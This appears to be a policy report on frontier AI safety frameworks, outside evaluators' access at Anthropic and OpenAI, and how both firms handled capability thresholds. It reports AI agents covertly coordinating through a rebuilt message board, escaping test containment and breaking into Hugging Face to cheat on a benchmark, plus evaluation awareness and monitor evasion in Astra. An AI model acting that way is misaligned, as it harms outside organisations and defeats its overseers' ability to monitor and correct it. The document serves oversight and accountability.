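California must start publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents in January 2027, which will provide more information about compliance with SB 53. But according to the law firm ZwillGen, the data will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which company had which incident.

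### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies reached the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

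Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a large developer far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

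The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, because the models were still being tested when they escaped. If it does not, a company could break its promises about containing an unreleased model without breaking the Act.

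## Reviews by outside evaluators with inside access

Many promises in a framework concern things the public never sees, such as how a model behaves during training or whether the company's monitoring would catch it misbehaving. Outsiders can check these only if the company gives them access. The company usually chooses the evaluators and decides what they see, how long they have and what it may cut from their report. These terms matter as much as the evaluators' skill, because even evaluators who make no mistakes can miss a serious problem if they see only what the company selects.

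### Testing, reviewing and auditing

The most familiar kind of outside evaluation is testing a model shortly before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work and cyberattacks. METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government AI institutes assessed its earlier o3 model. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that these assessors got early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

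Outside evaluators with inside access may still have too little time to test a model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about how little time it had with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and expected that the models would have performed better with more testing effort. A rushed test tends to underestimate a model's capabilities, so a low score from one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

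Testing the final version also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself. But the model that got into outside systems was indeed one that OpenAI had not released.

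An evaluator can instead check a company's *risk argument*, its written case that the danger is low enough. The evaluator asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and what the company has overlooked. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This kind of review can give a different result from a test, since a model may be harmless even if the company's argument for this is poor.

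A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its framework says. It depends more on records of decisions than on the model's answers, and a company could pass by following a weak framework. METR has been careful not to claim to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not auditing, because it had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal expectation that its results would inform deployment decisions.

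Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. This is a good objection to auditing a claim such as "our models are well aligned", but it applies much less to simpler claims, such as OpenAI's statement that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

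### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how far to trust an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which depend on how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
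| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-2, the level recommended for the leading companies, might read internal test results and interview staff, but could not rule out that the company had hidden something important. The audit would therefore still require some trust in the company.

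Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond individual models to security, internal use and how a company makes decisions. They also want findings to expire, with each audit stating the conditions under which it holds, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Reviews can take longer than that to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later.

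*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, all of which could benefit if companies adopted auditing. But the paper also proposes restrictions on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

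### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, such as when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. This power is useful because the Trust could ask for a review that managers would rather avoid. But the Trust can't block a release over an unfavourable review, except in the rare cases where it has to approve the report.

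Anthropic published a pilot sabotage risk report, along with METR's review and an internal one, before it had to. According to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company did this as practice for obligations that might come later.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because METR is there by agreement, while a bank can't remove its examiners.

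Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's model had broken into in July.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Five days after the arrangement was announced, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to do under older terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report, and Anthropic could have cut any part of their review or stopped its publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions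 in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had much better access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

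METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. One calculation, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers reduced this to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

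METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it. METR was free to share its main conclusions, say that its findings depended on redacted material, and list important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

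That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs. But it would apply to almost any revealing evidence on this subject. Although METR gained a stronger right to publish, the public got less of the evidence, probably in part because METR had seen much more sensitive material. Readers now have METR's independent opinion as well as Anthropic's, but they still have to take much of it on trust.

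### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September that his company would match Anthropic and give outside evaluators employee-level access. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

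| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether their reasoning would give this away | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
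| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

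Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It will also see some of OpenAI's private tests, many transcripts and the documents underlying OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

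OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction, because a misaligned model could do damage before release and the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above management will know what the report left out. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

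Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation, for example that a monitor often fails, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

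This rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee could be wrong. But people inside a company often know about problems that its records don't show, and few will speak freely if their employer has to approve what they said.

Assessors at both companies therefore have to accept redactions, but can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September, its principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If a report describes a way past a safeguard, a delay protects the public by giving the company time to fix the problem before attackers can read about it. A delay is harder to justify if the report is about how the company makes decisions.

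Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but its conclusions deserve less weight than those of an evaluator with more distance from OpenAI.

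METR also reviewed four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to model releases. This avoids the rush before a launch, though companies still have to volunteer.

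### What changed after reviews

METR's most critical review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

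In response, Anthropic proposed changes to the report, and METR considered them in a second review. METR said it expected the public version to change accordingly, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report still relied substantially on private evidence, and METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR had agreed all along that the risk was very low, because other evidence suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and the review improved Anthropic's argument but gave the company no reason to change the model or its safeguards.

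Anthropic had revised another document in a similar way two months earlier. METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then a revised version from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the March version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

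Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

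Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious, and Anthropic informed everyone affected by the four known incidents. This is the clearest example of an outside review changing what a company did as well as what it wrote, even though METR had not yet read the transcripts. But the first scan could have missed an incident that left no obvious trace of internet access, and Anthropic relied on its own model to judge the flagged transcripts.

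Evaluators have also attacked companies' internal monitoring, with permission, to see whether a misaligned model could get past it. METR lists two such exercises from 2026, each lasting three weeks. A METR employee tested some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by testing a released model, which is useful to companies whose safety arguments rely on monitoring. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to a further test by METR. The exercise at Anthropic covered only part of its systems, so it could not show that the rest were secure.

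Advice before release is especially valuable for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to assess the risks of one such model, gpt-oss-120b, and in October 2025 published its recommendations and OpenAI's responses to them. This is more informative than a company's statement that it consulted experts, because readers can compare the advice with what OpenAI did. However, the review covered OpenAI's methods and was not an independent test of the model.

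The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute reported this on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default. By the end of August, Anthropic had changed some of its security and alignment practices in response to this incident and the ones in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system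 cards but had not fixed them before the incident. The outside test led to improvements, but only after the test itself had caused harm.

METR's review of the August Risk Report revealed a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just under 2, but that the company thought it plausible the true figure was higher than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

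METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic gave grounds other than the review for this decision. The review may still have contributed, but its public text doesn't show whether it did.

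### Who gets invited

Nearly all of these reviews depended on a company's consent, so they are an unrepresentative sample. A developer with something to hide can refuse to invite evaluators, and one that does invite them can choose people it expects to be sympathetic or limit them to a question on which it will do well. Readers can therefore infer little about Anthropic's competitors from a favourable review of Anthropic, or about the next training run from a review of the last.

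Some of METR's earlier agreements also allowed a company to stop it from publishing. In May, METR published criticism of the February 2026 Risk Report, which shows that unfavourable findings could reach the public, but readers could not tell whether a company had blocked others. Redactions were not always important. Lucas Sato of METR said that those in its GPT-5 evaluation covered things like longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none affected its conclusions.

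METR is less vulnerable to financial pressure than a paid auditor because it relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But companies also give it access and free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of work without their cooperation, so a falling-out with one of them would still hurt its work.

METR and Anthropic also have personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of frameworks, wrote the pilot sabotage report that METR reviewed, with three others. This doesn't show that METR was lenient with Anthropic, but expert reviewers without such connections are hard to find in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

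Companies have legitimate reasons to be selective about outside access. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during four tests that an outside partner had built. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time, but someone who broke into an evaluator's systems could find secrets from several AI companies.

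Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses the problem of selection. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still prevent Transluce from investigating an awkward question by declining access, but the public will know about the refusal.

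## What happened when models reached the thresholds

A framework requires little of a company until one of its models comes close to a threshold. The company then has to decide whether the model has crossed it and, if so, put the promised safeguards in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to make this decision several times since 2025. Both had prepared fairly well for the early cases, which concerned biology, but much less well for the later ones.

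### Biological safeguards in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Anthropic could no longer show that the model was unable to significantly help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Its plans for these protections, published the previous October, included filters that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

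Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also weakened the security standard it was about to activate. It changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working under a government's control. The earlier text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is hard for any company. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

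At about the same time, OpenAI's models were approaching the company's High threshold for biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. In both cases, the company knew roughly what it needed to build and started before it was sure that a model had crossed the threshold.

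### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic had more trouble with AI R&D-4, its former threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It created this threshold in March 2025 by splitting an earlier one in two.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A few months earlier, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February as well.

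The threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. The company did much of that work without first having to settle whether the model had reached the threshold, which was a useful precaution. Still, it was less cautious than it had been about biology in May 2025, when it treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. In February 2026 it decided that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, although it could barely rule this out.

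Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the threshold, AI R&D-4, which had lasted less than eleven months. The replacement was much harder to meet. It required a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which the new policy described as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster growth in what AI can do or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant faster growth in capabilities, which is probably harder to achieve, but said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. In November, the company announced that it had nevertheless met the new threshold.

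### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most difficult case began with a research model that it never planned to release. In May and June 2026, the company was training several such models with reinforcement learning. It ran many copies of each as agents, which work on tasks by themselves. In many of the training tasks, it did not allow the agents to communicate with one another or use the internet, but some found ways to do both.

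OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and cybersecurity tests resumed, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

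The agents had rebuilt the message board by 8 July. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, traced the intrusion to its own models the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the following weeks.

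The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had found it. They therefore attacked another company for no gain in their scores. A few agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

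The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent any of this. Its rule on misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models covers "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether that includes testing. OpenAI has its testers use versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, and the framework's section on measuring capabilities sets no rules for containing those versions, so testing could be one of the more dangerous ways to use a model.

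OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the company had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

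METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore covered the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, which would be better evidence of how well the company manages risk.

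### Astra approaches the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was investigating the incident, it was also testing Astra, a new model that had played no part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only about six months earlier, in February.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI must also add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or the company forecasts that it will, whether or not it plans a release.

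OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, including isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all its work as an agent. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

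Slowing development is less than the halt that the framework describes. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the halt did not yet apply, because it had not concluded that Astra was Critical. It could also reasonably argue that specifying the new controls at once ended any duty to halt. Both arguments show how much freedom the rule leaves OpenAI, which decides when a model has reached Critical and when it has specified enough safeguards to continue.

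It is also unclear who was responsible for this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior staff were handling different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still formed a team.

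### The pause and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its safeguards. A "significant number" of Astra workloads also remained paused until they could meet the new security requirements.

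The company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. Automated systems check the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks.

OpenAI estimated that this would cost roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Constantin describes the cost as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. To use invented figures, if the monitored work took up 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take another 6:

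30 × 20% = 6

This is still a large and continuing expense. It also makes the promise more credible than a general statement about taking safety seriously.

OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If an alert was among the most serious, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. The response could therefore take an hour. That would have been quick enough in July, when the break-in developed over several days, but a more capable model might do serious damage in less time.

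### The Critical designation and release

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which its experts gave the model a goal and supervised it for safety, but did not help with the research. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. It also defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

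An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of Irregular's hardest type, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The framework's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short. It chose the more cautious interpretation, even though this meant stricter requirements.

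In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model widely two days later but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The decision followed the framework's usual procedure.

OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident as the basis for a test that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A week later, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model would be reliable everywhere.

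In SaferAI's terms, OpenAI had a threshold for the risk but none for the controls, because its framework did not define in advance which results from safeguard tests would be good enough. OpenAI specified the safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient within 25 days of its first announcement, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

### What caused each step

OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the slowdown. In August it cited both the incident and the findings about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 1 September it said that, after the incident, it had paused for two weeks to harden its training systems. According to the system card, OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluations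 after the incident, then strengthened them when it found that Astra might be Critical.

The table compares each step with the framework's requirements. The last column is a judgement based on these accounts.

| Step | What the framework required | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| After the incident: pause on research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | No specific rule | The incident |
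| By 18 August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning | A halt only if a model reached Critical | Mostly the incident |
| By 18 August: monitoring of tool use in reinforcement learning and evaluations | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of High cybersecurity models | The incident |
| From 7 August: pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls, and monitoring of all its tool use | Extra safeguards during development | The framework |
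| Until 28 August: largest reinforcement learning run held back | Extra safeguards for models likely to reach Critical | Both |
| 1 September: Critical designation | A decision based on tests and expert judgement | The framework |
| 3 September: release with stronger safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Both |

The framework required strong safeguards for the release, and the incident influenced which ones OpenAI chose. For example, the company gave customers a version of the misalignment monitoring it had built for its own use.

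Outside pressure may also have contributed. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident later that month, too late to explain the pause. Both gave OpenAI another reason to act cautiously and to do so in public.

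### The case that the framework slowed development

Forlini gives the framework more credit. She writes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and that the framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

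The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, although the model had not broken into anything. This is how an if-then commitment should operate. Without a threshold, the company might have treated the same results mainly as a sign of progress. The framework also gave staff a recognised reason to interrupt valuable work. OpenAI says the new requirements caused great cost and delay to its research.

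The delay caused by the framework is harder to estimate. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about the model's cyber capabilities, but has not said when it would otherwise have released it. The two-week pause, which got the most attention, seems to have been mainly a response to the incident. The framework's clearest effect was that OpenAI stopped individual Astra workloads until they met its new requirements.

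The incident may even have shortened the delay the framework caused. By 7 August OpenAI had spent more than two weeks isolating its research systems and expanding its monitoring. If it had discovered Astra's abilities before doing this work, it would have had to choose between a longer halt and weaker safeguards. Nobody knows which it would have chosen, so the case is only weak evidence that the framework alone would have been enough.

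### Safeguards specified too late

OpenAI had almost 16 months to make its planned update for Critical models, from the 2025 version of its framework to the announcement about Astra. OpenAI had not published the update when it designated the model Critical, or when it released the model two days later.

As of 5 December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite it promised in August either. The September designation linked to OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, although it does list the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The company's November account of its precautions does not replace the framework. Its September guidelines on safety cases for training address part of the gap, but they are also separate from the framework.

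OpenAI could have settled some questions in advance without predicting how Astra would behave, such as how isolated a Critical model must be, who can restart paused work, and what evidence would justify a release. Instead, it had to answer all of these in August, when every week of discussion delayed a valuable product. For other safeguards, OpenAI could fairly argue that detailed plans made in 2025 would have been wrong. Few people then expected hundreds of separate test runs to start cooperating, and a list of safeguards written for a single misbehaving model might have missed this. Anthropic gave up similar lists for future models because it found them too rigid.

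How OpenAI handles biology will show whether it has learned from this. In Astra's system card, OpenAI rates the model as High but not Critical in biology and says it is "beginning to prepare" for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. It has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and expanded its list of possible safeguards. Astra scored below the level of concern on all four of the current tests for Critical. But three of those tests were new, and OpenAI set their levels provisionally after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, acknowledging that the choice was difficult. OpenAI has at least begun preparing before a model reaches the threshold, but it is still working out how to tell when one has.

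### Tests that models may recognise

Better planning would not help if the tests failed to show that a model had reached a threshold. Astra's system card names evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limit on what its alignment results can show. When a model may suspect a test, its good behaviour during that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This does not mean that Astra behaved better because it recognised the tests.

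The British government's AI Security Institute examined Astra before its release. It found that the model could do more reasoning without writing it down than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and had more control over what it did write. Both abilities could help a model avoid monitoring. The institute did not test whether Astra evaded monitors, and did not have enough time to finish testing the model as an agent.

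OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. This is awkward because monitoring a model's reasoning is one of the main safeguards the company expanded after the Hugging Face incident. The evidence mostly comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, and monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did better in some of them. Overall, Astra respected security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

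*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, argues that safety depends on people being able to audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate afterwards. Monitoring is less likely to catch what audits missed if the model can both recognise an audit and control what its written reasoning reveals.

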